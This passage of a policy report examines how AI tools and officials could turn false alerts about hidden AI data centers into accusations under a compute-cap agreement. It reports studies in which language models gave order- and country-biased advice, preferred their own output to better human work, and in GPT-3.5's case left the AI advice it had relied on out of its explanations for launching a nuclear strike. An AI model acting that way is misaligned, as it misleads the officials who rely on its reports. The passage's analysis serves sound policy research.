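| ERNIE 4.5 | 41% | 48% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 86% | 50% |
| GLM-4.7 | 72% | 77% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44% | 63% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48% | 49% | 65% |
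| Qwen3 | 52% | 63% | 63% |

The first column shows that the choice of model matters, since a government that consulted GLM would get advice against cooperating far more often than one that consulted ERNIE. It doesn't show which models gave good advice, because the scenarios have no correct answers and the researchers had no answers from human experts for comparison. Refusing to join a treaty could be sensible in some of the scenarios. A model's caution in a crisis doesn't reliably predict its advice on treaties. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

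The other columns are more worrying. All the models were far more consistent than chance, since a coin would give the same result all five times only about 6% of the time, but ERNIE and Llama still changed their answer at least once on about half the questions. The options were in random order, so a model that ignored the order would choose the second one about half the time. Llama chose it 65% of the time. An agency that asked only once would have trouble detecting either problem, but it could easily detect both by asking again with the options in a different order.

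Answers also depended on which country the model was advising. GLM declined to cooperate in 77% of its answers when advising the United States and 92% when advising China. Gemini declined in 86% of its answers for the United States and 75% for China, while GPT's rates were almost equal for the two countries. Jensen and colleagues point out that different countries may have good reasons to act differently, so these gaps are not proof of bias. They also cite a study based on United Nations Security Council records in which models generally favored Western countries and disfavored Russia.

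A country's record is relevant to a compliance assessment because it affects how likely cheating is in the first place. But if a model rates the same warehouse as more suspicious in one country than in another, and the assessment doesn't disclose this, the reader may mistake the rating for evidence about the warehouse. An agency could check for this by changing the country's name in the file and running the model again.

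All eight models are older than those in Epoch's November test, and newer ones may be more consistent. The questions were also much simpler than assessing a compliance file, since they asked what a state should do rather than whether the evidence showed a violation.

### Leading questions

An official who wants to support an accusation might ask a language model, "What evidence shows that this building is an undeclared data center?" A more neutral question would be, "What is this building most likely to be?" The first question encourages the model to list suspicious details even if the building is a refrigerated warehouse.

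The nuclear benchmark tested something similar in its escalation scenarios. The researchers added a sentence calling the situation a threat to the state's survival and another mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, without changing the events or the options. This loaded wording had a fairly modest effect. DeepSeek chose nuclear threats or nuclear use in 24% of its answers, up from 16%. The figure rose by about four points for GPT and GLM, and the other five models showed no significant change. The test can't show whether similar wording would change a model's view of the facts, or how it affects arms-control advice, because every question on arms control contained an added sentence and there was no plain version for comparison.

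An earlier experiment found a much larger effect when the extra statement came from another AI system. *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes five simulated crises between the United States and North Korea. Participants saw 25 warning indicators and, in some versions, an AI risk assessment supposedly based on them. The AI was reliable in the first four crises. In the fifth, it reported a 67% chance of a nuclear attack and recommended striking first, although the indicators did not look especially alarming.

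GPT-3.5 launched a strike in nine of ten runs with this advice, and GPT-4 did so in four of ten. Neither launched in any of its ten runs without it. These models are very old, and ten runs is a small sample. But a language model that received a detector's alert along with the raw evidence could be misled in the same way, especially if the detector had usually been right. The models were less likely to launch if the AI had made an obvious mistake in an earlier crisis, so including the detector's past errors in the file might help.

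GPT-3.5's explanations made the problem harder to see. In five of its nine launches, the explanation omitted the AI's advice and described the indicators themselves as dangerous. A reader would have counted the AI warning and the reading of the indicators as two separate reasons for alarm, when the second apparently came from the first.

### Hedges that disappear

A careful assessment may contain several uncertain steps. Suppose a model estimates an 80% chance that a building is a data center. If it is one, there is a 70% chance that it holds AI chips, and if it does, a 60% chance that nobody declared it. Each step is more likely than not, so a summary might describe the site as "probably an undeclared AI data center". But the chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34%, so the summary would probably be wrong even though it misstates no single step.

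Forms and menus can also remove hedges. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues let the models answer "None of the above" and propose something else. On arms control, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions. The main test let them choose only between cooperating and not cooperating, so its results would have left out those conditions. An agency whose form offered only "violation" and "no violation" would lose the same kind of information. Its analysts couldn't report that the evidence doesn't settle the question, which in many cases is the most useful answer.

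Models rarely decline to give a definite answer when the instructions tell them to choose. In the main test, they explicitly refused only six times in about 380,000 responses. They were following instructions, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but it means that a model's definite answer is weak evidence that the file justified one.

### Several copies of one model

An official who doubts an assessment might ask for a second opinion and get it from another copy of the same model. Suppose five human analysts each judge sites correctly 70% of the time, their mistakes are unrelated, and half the sites are covert and half innocent. When all five call a site covert, they will be right almost 99% of the time. If five copies of a model are also each right 70% of the time but always make the same mistakes, they will be right only 70% of the time when they all call a site covert.

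Real copies would fall somewhere between these extremes. Gemini gave the same answer all five times to 86% of the arms-control questions, but Jensen and colleagues note that consistency doesn't make an answer right. Repeated runs are useful mainly for revealing uncertainty. If two of five copies classify a building as a cryptocurrency mine and the others disagree, the analyst learns that the classification is uncertain. But all five may classify it as a covert data center because they share the same error.

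Models from different companies should give more independent opinions, though perhaps not as independent as they look. All eight models in the benchmark advised against acquiring nuclear weapons at least 98.9% of the time. They may agree because the advice is good, but also because the companies trained them on much the same texts and discouraged the same kinds of answer. *AI-nuclear integration* warns that if one model sees another's output, an error could spread between systems that appear to agree independently.

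Using a model to review a draft has a related weakness. In Epoch's November test, models preferred their own output to better human work. If an analyst made a model's assessment more cautious and the agency asked the same model which version was better, the model might choose its original.

### Testing models on cases with known answers

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 60 specialists that February. Its policy options list support for verification as one of the lower-risk uses of AI, while participants thought that AI support for nuclear decisions could be extremely dangerous. A model that drafts compliance assessments would combine elements of both uses, because it would sort evidence for inspectors and its summary might be the only thing a minister read before making an accusation. The federation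 also proposes a special testing program for AI in nuclear-related systems, covering reliability, deliberate attacks and how well people and AI work together.

For a compute agreement, the most useful test would give models realistic files on buildings whose true use the testers knew. Forecasting contests have known answers but few forged documents, and the nuclear benchmark has no correct answers. Old disputes such as the 1997 Kara Sea tremor would make poor tests unless the testers disguised them, because the models' training data probably includes how they ended. Invented files avoid that problem but may be tidier than real ones.

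The test would need many innocent cases. If a model made no false accusations in 25 innocent files, its actual rate of false accusations could still be as high as 11% (with 95% confidence). After 300 such files without a mistake, the upper limit would be about 1%. Running the same 25 files many times would mostly measure whether the model gives consistent answers, so it could not replace new cases. Even at a 1% rate, the 1,000 false alerts in the worldwide search would lead to about ten mistaken assessments, twice the number of real covert sites.

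Testers could then give the model each file again with a leading question, a different country's name or a forged permit. They could also have analysts judge some files alone and others with the model's draft, to see whether the draft improved or worsened their assessments.

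## Does machine analysis calm or worsen worst-case readings when time is short?

Machine analysis would probably calm leaders who had weeks to decide but alarm those who had only days. Software can sort evidence quickly and remind people how often alerts are wrong, but it can't clear the clouds over a suspected site or get inspectors admitted any sooner. Without time for those checks, more alerts mostly give leaders more reasons to fear the worst. National security officials already tend to be too sure of their judgments, even without machines.

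### How officials judge without a machine

The largest public study of how well officials judge uncertainty is Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), in the *Texas National Security Review*. It covers 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who took surveys at four defense colleges. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined, for a total of 63,130 judgments.

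The officials were far too confident. Statements they rated 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, where lower is better. Someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.250, and 68% of the officials did worse than that. The statements they rated more likely were true more often, so they knew something about the subjects, but their overconfidence roughly canceled out the benefit of that knowledge.

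The officials also leaned toward false positives. Friedman asked some of them, for example, for the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions, they added up to 110% on average, and to more than 100% on 244 of them. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false. A minister who is asked "Could this be a secret data center?" may therefore overestimate the chances that it is, and might also overestimate the chances that it is a cold store if asked about that instead.

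Friedman's real-world example is the aluminum tubes that Iraq was importing in 2002. US analysts trying to establish whether Iraq was building nuclear weapons concluded that the tubes were for uranium centrifuges, but the tubes were actually for conventional rockets. Analysts who had compared several possible uses from the start might have been less sure.

A little training helped. Friedman had a random group of officials spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, and almost all of the improvement came from greater caution. The trained group still did worse than it would have by answering 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so the study can't show how long the effect lasts.

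These were quick answers to survey questions, and officials may do better when they write a careful assessment. David Mandel and Alan Barnes, whose work Friedman cites, examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that the forecasts were underconfident. Friedman's sample also had no Chinese officials.

Friedman advises officials to treat a claim that seems unlikely as closer to 40% than 10% likely, which would be dangerous in a search for covert compute. The advice makes sense for his survey, in which statements rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. But if only one alert in 200 is correct, an official who followed it would treat a 0.5% chance as closer to 40%. Officials who have a good estimate of the base rate should adjust toward that rather than toward 50%.

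### When a small chance is enough to act

Even a perfectly calibrated official might act on an alert that is probably wrong. Let p be the probability of a violation, F the cost of acting against an innocent state, and M the cost of missing a violation. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore the better choice when:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

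If M is 99 times F, the threshold is 1%. In the worldwide search described earlier, a site that only the image program flagged had about a 0.5% chance of being covert, below the threshold. If a power program with the same weaknesses also flagged it, the chance rose to 1.5%, above the threshold. One weak extra piece of evidence would therefore change the decision, even though more than 98% of such sites would be innocent.

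It can therefore be reasonable to act on a worst-case reading even when it is probably wrong. An official who requests an inspection when the chance of cheating is 1.5% can still say that the site's operator is probably complying. Officials go wrong if they start to treat cheating as likely because missing it would be so serious.

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, recommended that analysts set out each major explanation and weigh separately how likely it was and how much harm would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. In 1984 US intelligence agencies had confidently reported that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war with the United States. The board thought the leaders' fear had been genuine and that the agencies had understated the risk. For a flagged building, the harm from wrongly rejecting the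 innocent explanation is F, and the harm from wrongly rejecting the guilty one is M.

F depends on what a government means to do. The costs below are invented, and M is 99 in every row.

| Response | F | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the other government privately | 1 | 1% |
| Accuse it publicly | 50 | 34% |
| Sabotage the site | 500 | 83% |

The table assumes that each response would stop a real violation. A private question might not, which would make M smaller and the threshold higher. Still, evidence that justifies a question can be far too weak to justify an accusation.

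A short breakout time raises M by removing later chances to catch the violator. Suppose that acting against an innocent state does 1 unit of harm and permanently missing a violation does 99. If the breakout time is nine months, an agency that does nothing today might get eight more checks, each with an even chance of exposing a real site in time. All eight would fail only once in 256 cases, so the expected harm from leaving a real site alone today is about 0.4 units rather than 99. Acting immediately is then justified only if the site is at least 72% likely to be real. If the violator needs only three days and no further check is possible, that threshold falls to 1%.

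Losing even one good check can greatly increase false alarms. Suppose 1,000 sites each have a 1.5% chance of being covert, so about 15 are real violations. A government that acts whenever the chance exceeds 1%, and has no time for a check, would act against all 1,000 sites, including about 985 innocent ones. If it had time for a check that flags 95% of covert sites and 2% of innocent ones, it would act against about 34 sites, 20 of them innocent, and miss about one real violation.

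Software can help estimate p, but F and M are mostly political judgments. When M is large, doubling it roughly halves the threshold, so two sensible ministers who agree about the evidence could still disagree about what to do. M is also easy to exaggerate under a strict cap. A leader who confuses passing the cap with gaining a dangerous capability might skip checks that there was time to make.

### How software could calm leaders

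A program could show, next to each new alert, the share of similar past alerts that turned out to be correct. It would show the same figure, such as one in 200, on a quiet day and during a crisis, when a frightened official might forget it. A language model's own estimate would vary more. The method requires a record of past alerts, so in the first years of an agreement the figure would be largely a guess, and the program would keep showing it even if it was wrong.

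Software could also offer other explanations. An official could ask a model to argue that a building is a cryptocurrency mine, and then to list the evidence that would distinguish a mine from an AI data center. Considering more than one possibility might counteract the tendency toward false positives that Friedman found.

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes an expert workshop on an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. It concludes that an AI adviser might break up groupthink by questioning leaders' assumptions and arguing against their preferred plan, but might also strengthen it if people thought the adviser was nearly always right. One expert compared using such an adviser to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and junior analysts would presumably hesitate to contradict either.

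The workshop also suggested that AI might slow decisions down. When the experts heard about a hypothetical assistant that recommended military options, they immediately wanted to know how it worked. Chivvis and Kavanagh point out that the United States could lose the initiative because of such delays. In a dispute over a suspicious building, a delay could help if the breakout time allows it. The workshop was a discussion rather than an experiment, so it is better evidence of what might happen than of how often it would happen.

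The most practical benefit of machine analysis may be speed. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives examples from missile warning. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect readings that suggest a faulty sensor. Agahi presents these as ways AI could help, and gives no error rates.

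Similar tools could save a compute agency a lot of time. In the earlier example, 25 analysts needed four weeks to check 1,000 alerts at four hours each. If software cut each check to ten minutes, they could finish in about seven hours. Even if the breakout time was only three days, more than two days would remain.

Those two days are useful only if the agency can act on them. For the hardest cases, such as cryptocurrency mines, it would need an answer from the other government or a visit. At Kumchang-ri, the visit came nine months after the suspicion became public, and faster analysis would have shortened that delay very little.

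### How software could alarm them

In a crisis, an agency might lower its alert threshold to avoid missing anything. In the earlier example, lowering it from "low" to "very low" increased the false alerts from 1,000 to 10,000. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would cancel out the time the software had saved, because the same 25 analysts would each need 67 hours, nearly all of a three-day breakout time even without sleep.

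The alerts could also seem to form a pattern. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that people tend to see other states' actions as more coordinated and intentional than they are. A map of 1,000 false alerts across China could look like a national concealment program, even though refrigerated warehouses and cryptocurrency mines had triggered the alerts.

A single precise number can worsen worst-case readings more than a map can. In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began using a computer model called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the model drew on 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic data, and a staff of about 200 kept it up to date. It rated the combined power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power as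 a share of that. Its experts thought the Soviet Union was safe from an American first strike at a score of 60, though they preferred 70, and they treated 40 as the critical threshold. By 1984 the score was 45. The Politburo reportedly received the results every month.

The score measured relative power, not the probability of an attack. Analysts linked the two by assuming that the United States might strike if it ever became strong enough. The worst-case reading was therefore part of the method before anyone entered data, and the use of a computer made it look like a measurement. The weights were reportedly based on factors that had been decisive in the Second World War, and those factors had little to do with whether Ronald Reagan wanted to start a nuclear war.

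The board could not establish how much VRYAN influenced the Politburo, and found no sign that the model was tied to military plans. Soviet leaders had other reasons to worry, including new American missiles in Europe. But an agency monitoring compute limits could easily produce a similar number. A "breakout risk score" that combined chip imports, new substations and hostile speeches might rise for months without any evidence of a hidden data center.

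Leaders may also feel pressure to match a rival's speed. A government that believes the other side's software can find a site and recommend a response within an hour may be afraid to spend a day checking its own alert. Agahi describes how AI greatly shortened the time the US military needed to choose targets in its 2026 war with Iran. She cites a strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence.

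Officials may also be less forgiving of errors that involve a machine. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. The result may not apply to false accusations, which kill nobody, but a government that makes one shouldn't assume that blaming its software will win sympathy.

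Whether software calms or alarms leaders depends partly on its quality. It is more likely to calm them if someone has measured its error rate and the second source of evidence doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. But even excellent software is likely to raise the alarm when M is very high and no slower check can finish in time.

### False alarms of nuclear attack

Missile warning provides the best real-world evidence, because officers have had to judge machine alerts within minutes. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted how often American officers discussed warnings between January 1979 and June 1980. Duty officers first held a "display conference". If the threat seemed possible, they brought in more senior people for a "threat assessment conference". A "missile attack conference" would have included the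 president.

| Type of conference | Number in 18 months |
|---|---|
| Display conference, routine | 3,703 |
| Display conference, possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference | 4 |
| Missile attack conference | 0 |

Only one of the four threat assessments began with an actual missile launch, which was part of a Soviet training exercise. Another began when radar picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. The other two came from the warning system's computers.

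On November 9, 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow got into the live display at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a memoir by former CIA director Robert Gates about nighttime calls to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. The caller first said that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then that there were 2,200. One minute before he planned to call Carter, Brzezinski learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The date of these calls is uncertain, but the November 9 false alarm is well documented. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that officers canceled the alert because neither the satellites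 nor the radars showed any sign of missiles.

At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers, showed two missiles approaching from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, so a random error could make a test look like an attack. A faulty 46-cent chip was replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

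Bomber crews started their engines, but within minutes the command posts had concluded that the data was wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The fault recurred on June 6 while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. NORAD then changed the format of its test messages, and the Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warnings, under most conditions, with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

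The outcome of the Soviet false alarm of September 26, 1983, depended more on one person. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a warning center, saw satellite warnings of one American missile and then four more. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner that month, and relations with the United States were very tense. Petrov decided that the warning was false and did not report an attack. His main reason, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that the United States would have started a nuclear war with far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, reports that the system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches. Petrov believed that any of his colleagues would have reported an attack.

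People in these cases did much better than the officials in Friedman's survey. They had trained for the task, and they compared the alert with a second source that worked differently. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor and radar detected the missile itself, so sunlight on clouds could cause a false alarm from the satellites but not from the radar. Images and electricity records are a weaker pair, because a cold-storage warehouse can look suspicious in both.

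The decision rule also helps explain why the officers were cautious. Starting a nuclear war by mistake could be about as bad as failing to answer a real attack, which makes F roughly equal to M and puts the threshold around 50%. Starting a bomber's engines by mistake does much less harm, so it made sense to do that on weaker evidence. But even precautions can go too far. On June 3, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had already confirmed that there was no threat.

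These successes are less reassuring than they seem. If each of the 147 possible threats had carried a 2% chance of reaching the president as a false attack, the chance that none did would still have been about 5%. The record also has a survivorship bias, because few people would have survived to write about a false alarm that caused a nuclear war.

The United States has written the trade-off between speed and accuracy into its procedures. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly redacted instruction from 2011, which may since have been replaced. The instruction accepts more false reports in return for speed when warning commanders overseas, who have very little time to protect their forces from shorter-range missiles, but it requires warning of a nuclear attack on the United States to be "unambiguous".

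This difference fits the rule because a false warning that sends soldiers into a shelter has a low F, while one that leads to nuclear retaliation has an enormous F. However, Hayes worries that an error in the faster system could spread to the other because they share satellites and ground stations. Hayes also doubts that real-world warning can ever be as unambiguous as the instruction requires.

The instruction also shows how a safeguard can disappear when time is short. In peacetime, an operator at the overseas warning system must take two separate actions, such as pressing a button twice, to release a missile report. In a crisis or war, the site commander may require only one. The second action is a small safeguard against accidental releases, and dropping it saves very little time. A compute agency under pressure might be tempted to drop a more valuable safeguard, such as a second analyst's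 review.

Missile warnings resolve themselves, which is an advantage over suspicions about data centers. Petrov could tell after about 23 minutes that the warning was false, because no missiles had landed. If monitors suspect a hidden data center, the suspicion remains even when they see nothing happen, because a site can train a model without any visible sign.

False alarms can also frighten the other side. After newspapers reported the November 1979 incident, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger." The Carter administration replied that the complaint was "inaccurate and unacceptable", a response that one of its own advisers on the Soviet Union considered gratuitously insulting. In June 1980 reporters asked whether Soviet officers who saw an American alert might start their own, setting off a chain reaction. A US defense official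 would not promise that this couldn't happen, according to the National Security Archive.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists expect states to use threats to restrain one another's AI development, with or without an agreed cap. In early 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, joined Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in proposing a framework called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival getting close to superintelligence would sabotage the project, perhaps with a cyberattack and in the extreme with missiles. If every state expected this, none would try to race ahead. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state would attack before the danger arrived, based on intelligence about what its rival was doing.

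In August 2025, Jason Ross Arnold objected in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states can't observe one another well enough. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing to build superintelligence, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. If the United States then sabotaged the project, China could retaliate. States could also miss a real attempt at superintelligence, because the decisive advance might be a new algorithm that no satellite can see. Arnold points to DeepSeek-R1, which surprised US policymakers in January 2025.

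Fast progress makes this worse. A state that suspects a breakthrough must choose between waiting for better information and attacking now, and it may fear permanent domination more than retaliation. In the decision rule, M becomes so large that very weak evidence could justify an attack. Arnold adds that each side knows the other is making the same calculation. If China expects an American attack on weak evidence, it has a reason to strike first, which gives the United States more reason to fear China.

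Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, concede that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could plausibly lead states to escalate early or by mistake. But they argue that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Their framework is meant to reduce it by having states discuss which activities they would not tolerate, start with mild sabotage before anything severe, and gradually build ways to verify what the other side is doing. They also think there would be time for this, since most projections suggest that fully automated AI research would need months to years to produce superintelligence.

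Part of this is persuasive. States would fear a rival's superintelligence even if their response to it had no name, and months would allow far more checking than days. Verification would directly reduce false positives, if it worked. Delaney similarly argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the stability of such an arrangement depends crucially on verification, because without it each side is under pressure to break out first. But Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to push states into adopting serious verification. False positives would be most likely before verification was in place, when states would be relying on spying and threats.

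Starting with mild sabotage doesn't solve the problem either. It makes each mistake less harmful, but a lower F also lowers the threshold for acting. If F were 5 for a small cyberattack on an innocent site, with M still at 99, the threshold would be just under 5%. A state could follow the rule correctly and attack a site that had a 95% chance of being innocent. Gradual escalation could therefore lead to more attacks on innocent projects, though milder ones.

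Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that early sabotage would show a rival that it had crossed a line. This makes sense if the rival has crossed one and knows it. But if a Chinese cloud company lost a data center to an American cyberattack, its government might have no idea what it was supposed to stop doing. It would probably improve security and reveal less about other sites. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival hardens its projects and rejects demands for transparency, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions. An innocent state that had just been attacked might do both, so an attack based on a false positive could produce the evidence for a second, more serious attack.

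Their answer therefore reasonably defends MAIM against the charge that it creates the danger, but it doesn't show that states would make few enough mistakes for the framework to be stable. They don't estimate how often a state would misread an innocent project, or how many mistakes deterrence could survive. An agreed compute cap would have an advantage here, because an accused state would at least know which rule it had supposedly broken and could offer to let someone count its chips.

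## What procedures can stop a false alert from becoming an accusation?

Reviews inside the agency that receives a false alert, and contacts between the two governments before either goes public, could stop the alert from becoming an accusation. Internal reviews take hours or days but can't settle the hardest cases, because a cryptocurrency mine and an AI data center may leave the same evidence. An inspection usually can settle them, but under the most detailed draft treaty, a question, an answer and a visit could take six days or more. In three days or less, 10,000 H100 chips could exceed the strictest proposed cap.

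### Checks inside the agency

When software flags a building, the alert could show how often similar alerts have been wrong. The West Point cadets in the aircraft experiment paid attention to such information, but the young civilians hardly did, so officials might also need training.

Testers can do the work of measuring error rates before the agreement starts, so it takes no time in a crisis. To be 95% confident that a program wrongly flags fewer than one innocent building in 1,000, they would need to run it on about 3,000 innocent buildings without a false alert. To be equally confident that it finds at least 90% of hidden sites, they would need 29 successes in a row. They could test it on declared data centers instead of hidden ones, though nobody would have tried to disguise those. If they published the detection rate for each size of site, a violator could use it to decide how small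 to build.

A second team could then judge the case without seeing the first team's conclusion. A team that knew the conclusion might agree with it, as people in the robot experiment often did. In the earlier example, leaders received 23 reports, three of which were about real sites. Suppose a second team reviews all 23 and keeps 90% of the reports about real sites but 10% of those about innocent ones. About 57% of the remaining reports would be correct, up from 13%.

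The improvement depends on the two teams making different mistakes. Most of the 20 innocent sites would be mines or ordinary data centers, which look much the same to anyone reading the same file. If the second team kept 60% of them, only 18% of the remaining reports would be correct. The second team would therefore need new evidence, in addition to not knowing the first result. The agency would also have to mix in files that the first team had cleared, because a team given only suspicious files could guess the first result. That might add a day or two to each case, and more people would see secret sources.

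An agency could also require each assessment to include the most plausible innocent explanation and an observation that would distinguish it from the guilty one. If a suspected data center might be a cold store, that observation might be refrigerated trucks or electricity use that rises in summer. This takes an hour or two and reveals nothing to outsiders. The evidence that it helps is indirect, and comes mainly from the officials Friedman studied, who tended to overrate whichever claim they were asked about. A violator who disguises a data center as a cold store has prepared the innocent explanation in advance and may have hired the trucks too, so an agency shouldn't close a case just because an innocent explanation fits.

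Finally, the agency could forbid whoever summarizes the assessment for a minister to replace its probabilities with words. If analysts think there is a 34% chance that a building is an undeclared AI data center, the summarizer should give that figure and state exactly what it refers to. Keeping the numbers takes almost no time and lets the agency check later how well calibrated its analysts were. In Friedman's study, two minutes of training on overconfidence slightly improved officials' judgments, and regular feedback on their own record might help more.

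A single number can also seem more certain than it is, as the KGB's VRYAN score did. The report should therefore show how much an alert's chance of being correct depends on the assumed base rate. If a minister saw that this chance could be 0.5% or 5%, depending on how many covert sites the analysts assumed, they would know that much of the estimate came from a guess about the other government.

### Testing detectors together

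Governments could test detection software together before using it on a suspected site. They might run it on a shared set of images that included declared data centers, cold-storage warehouses, mines and factories in the United States and China. This could reveal if a program trained on American sites made more mistakes in China. It would also reduce later arguments about whether the accuser's software was reliable.

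Daley cites a precedent from nuclear testing, where an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and trying out ideas that later went into the test ban treaty's monitoring system. The group's work shows that joint technical tests can come before a political agreement, but AI changes too fast for a process that slow. Daley proposes short cycles of testing, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises or parallel national ones. The tests would measure what each system detects, how quickly it warns and what other information it leaks.

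Shared images could help a cheater, who could run the same software on designs for a hidden site until one produced no alert. To limit this, governments could share one set of images for practice and let a joint panel keep another set secret for the real test. They could also keep their best detectors to themselves and use the joint detector as a check. If a national detector flagged a building and the joint one didn't, officials would have a reason to look for more evidence before saying anything.

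### Sharing the evidence

Access to the original data lets other experts notice mistakes, such as an image that is altered, out of date or of the wrong building. The test-ban organization already gives its members the sensor data, so governments can do their own analysis. Similarly, the technical body in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering it. But the draft does not oblige either government to hand over images from its own spy satellites. To protect those images, a government could buy a commercial image of the same building and share that instead, which might take a few hours, or several days if it was cloudy.

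The suspected state could also make its activities easier to monitor. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, propose this for American and Russian nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting those arsenals, was about to expire, and Russia opposed intrusive inspections. Under their proposal, both countries would keep the treaty's limits, resume exchanging data and agree not to interfere with each other's satellites. They would also open missile silos as a satellite passed overhead and put identifying codes on bombers and mobile launchers. They might also uncover the warheads on a missile. A satellite couldn't tell real warheads from decoys, but the total count would set an upper limit on the number of real ones.

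Relying on satellites in this way has some precedent. The US Senate never ratified the SALT II treaty of 1979, but both sides observed it until 1986 without on-site inspections. Morić and Korda concede that their plan would leave some uncertainty, but they expect it to be easier to negotiate than inspections and to make cheating more expensive.

An upper limit might work for compute too. Governments could agree to keep all large cooling equipment outdoors and uncovered, so that the visible equipment would limit how many chips a building could run. This could clear a warehouse with a misleading roof, but not a cryptocurrency mine or a cold store, which do have a lot of cooling. A violator could hide its chillers indoors, but an inspector who found them would have evidence of a breach even if the chips were gone.

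### Asking the other government

Asking the other government privately is the easiest way to draw on what it knows. It may be able to produce a building permit or a customer's name within hours. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a government with a concern notifies the other side, the technical body and the Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. The other side must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain within five days. Scher and colleagues modeled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days.

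Asking a state about an alert also warns it if it is guilty. Ten thousand H100s fill about 1,250 servers, and five days might be enough to move some of them. The draft lets officials from another party search vehicles leaving a suspected site, but only after the Council has called for an inspection. During the five days before that, monitors would have to rely on satellites and other intelligence to notice a line of trucks leaving the site.

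*Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (2026), by Sara Al-Sayed of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, examines the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as a possible model for such a channel. The centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987, still exchange standard messages about arms control around the clock. Al-Sayed thinks a similar channel for AI could help governments explain alarming events before they escalate. Even agreeing on a message format could make officials work out technical and organizational questions they might otherwise put off.

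Al-Sayed thinks the main limitation is that governments use the nuclear centers to send messages about their own weapons, whereas private companies develop the most advanced AI. The US government regulates those companies lightly, and it learned of some recent hacking incidents only because the companies reported them. Al-Sayed concludes that a channel would be pointless without domestic regulation and ways to hold companies accountable.

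A compute cap would solve part of this problem, because each government would have to make its companies declare their chips. But the government that receives the question might still not know about a hidden site, just as many of the public bodies in Zhejiang didn't know about the malware. It could answer honestly that it knew of no data center there and later appear to have lied. The message format should therefore let a government reply that it doesn't know yet and is investigating.

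According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, monitors could investigate that site or company more closely if the answer didn't settle the matter. The paper compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's slow and expensive practice of remeasuring a facility's whole stock of nuclear material. Monitors could then ask for more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, they could impose part of a penalty or demand that the suspected state temporarily switch off some or all of its AI clusters.

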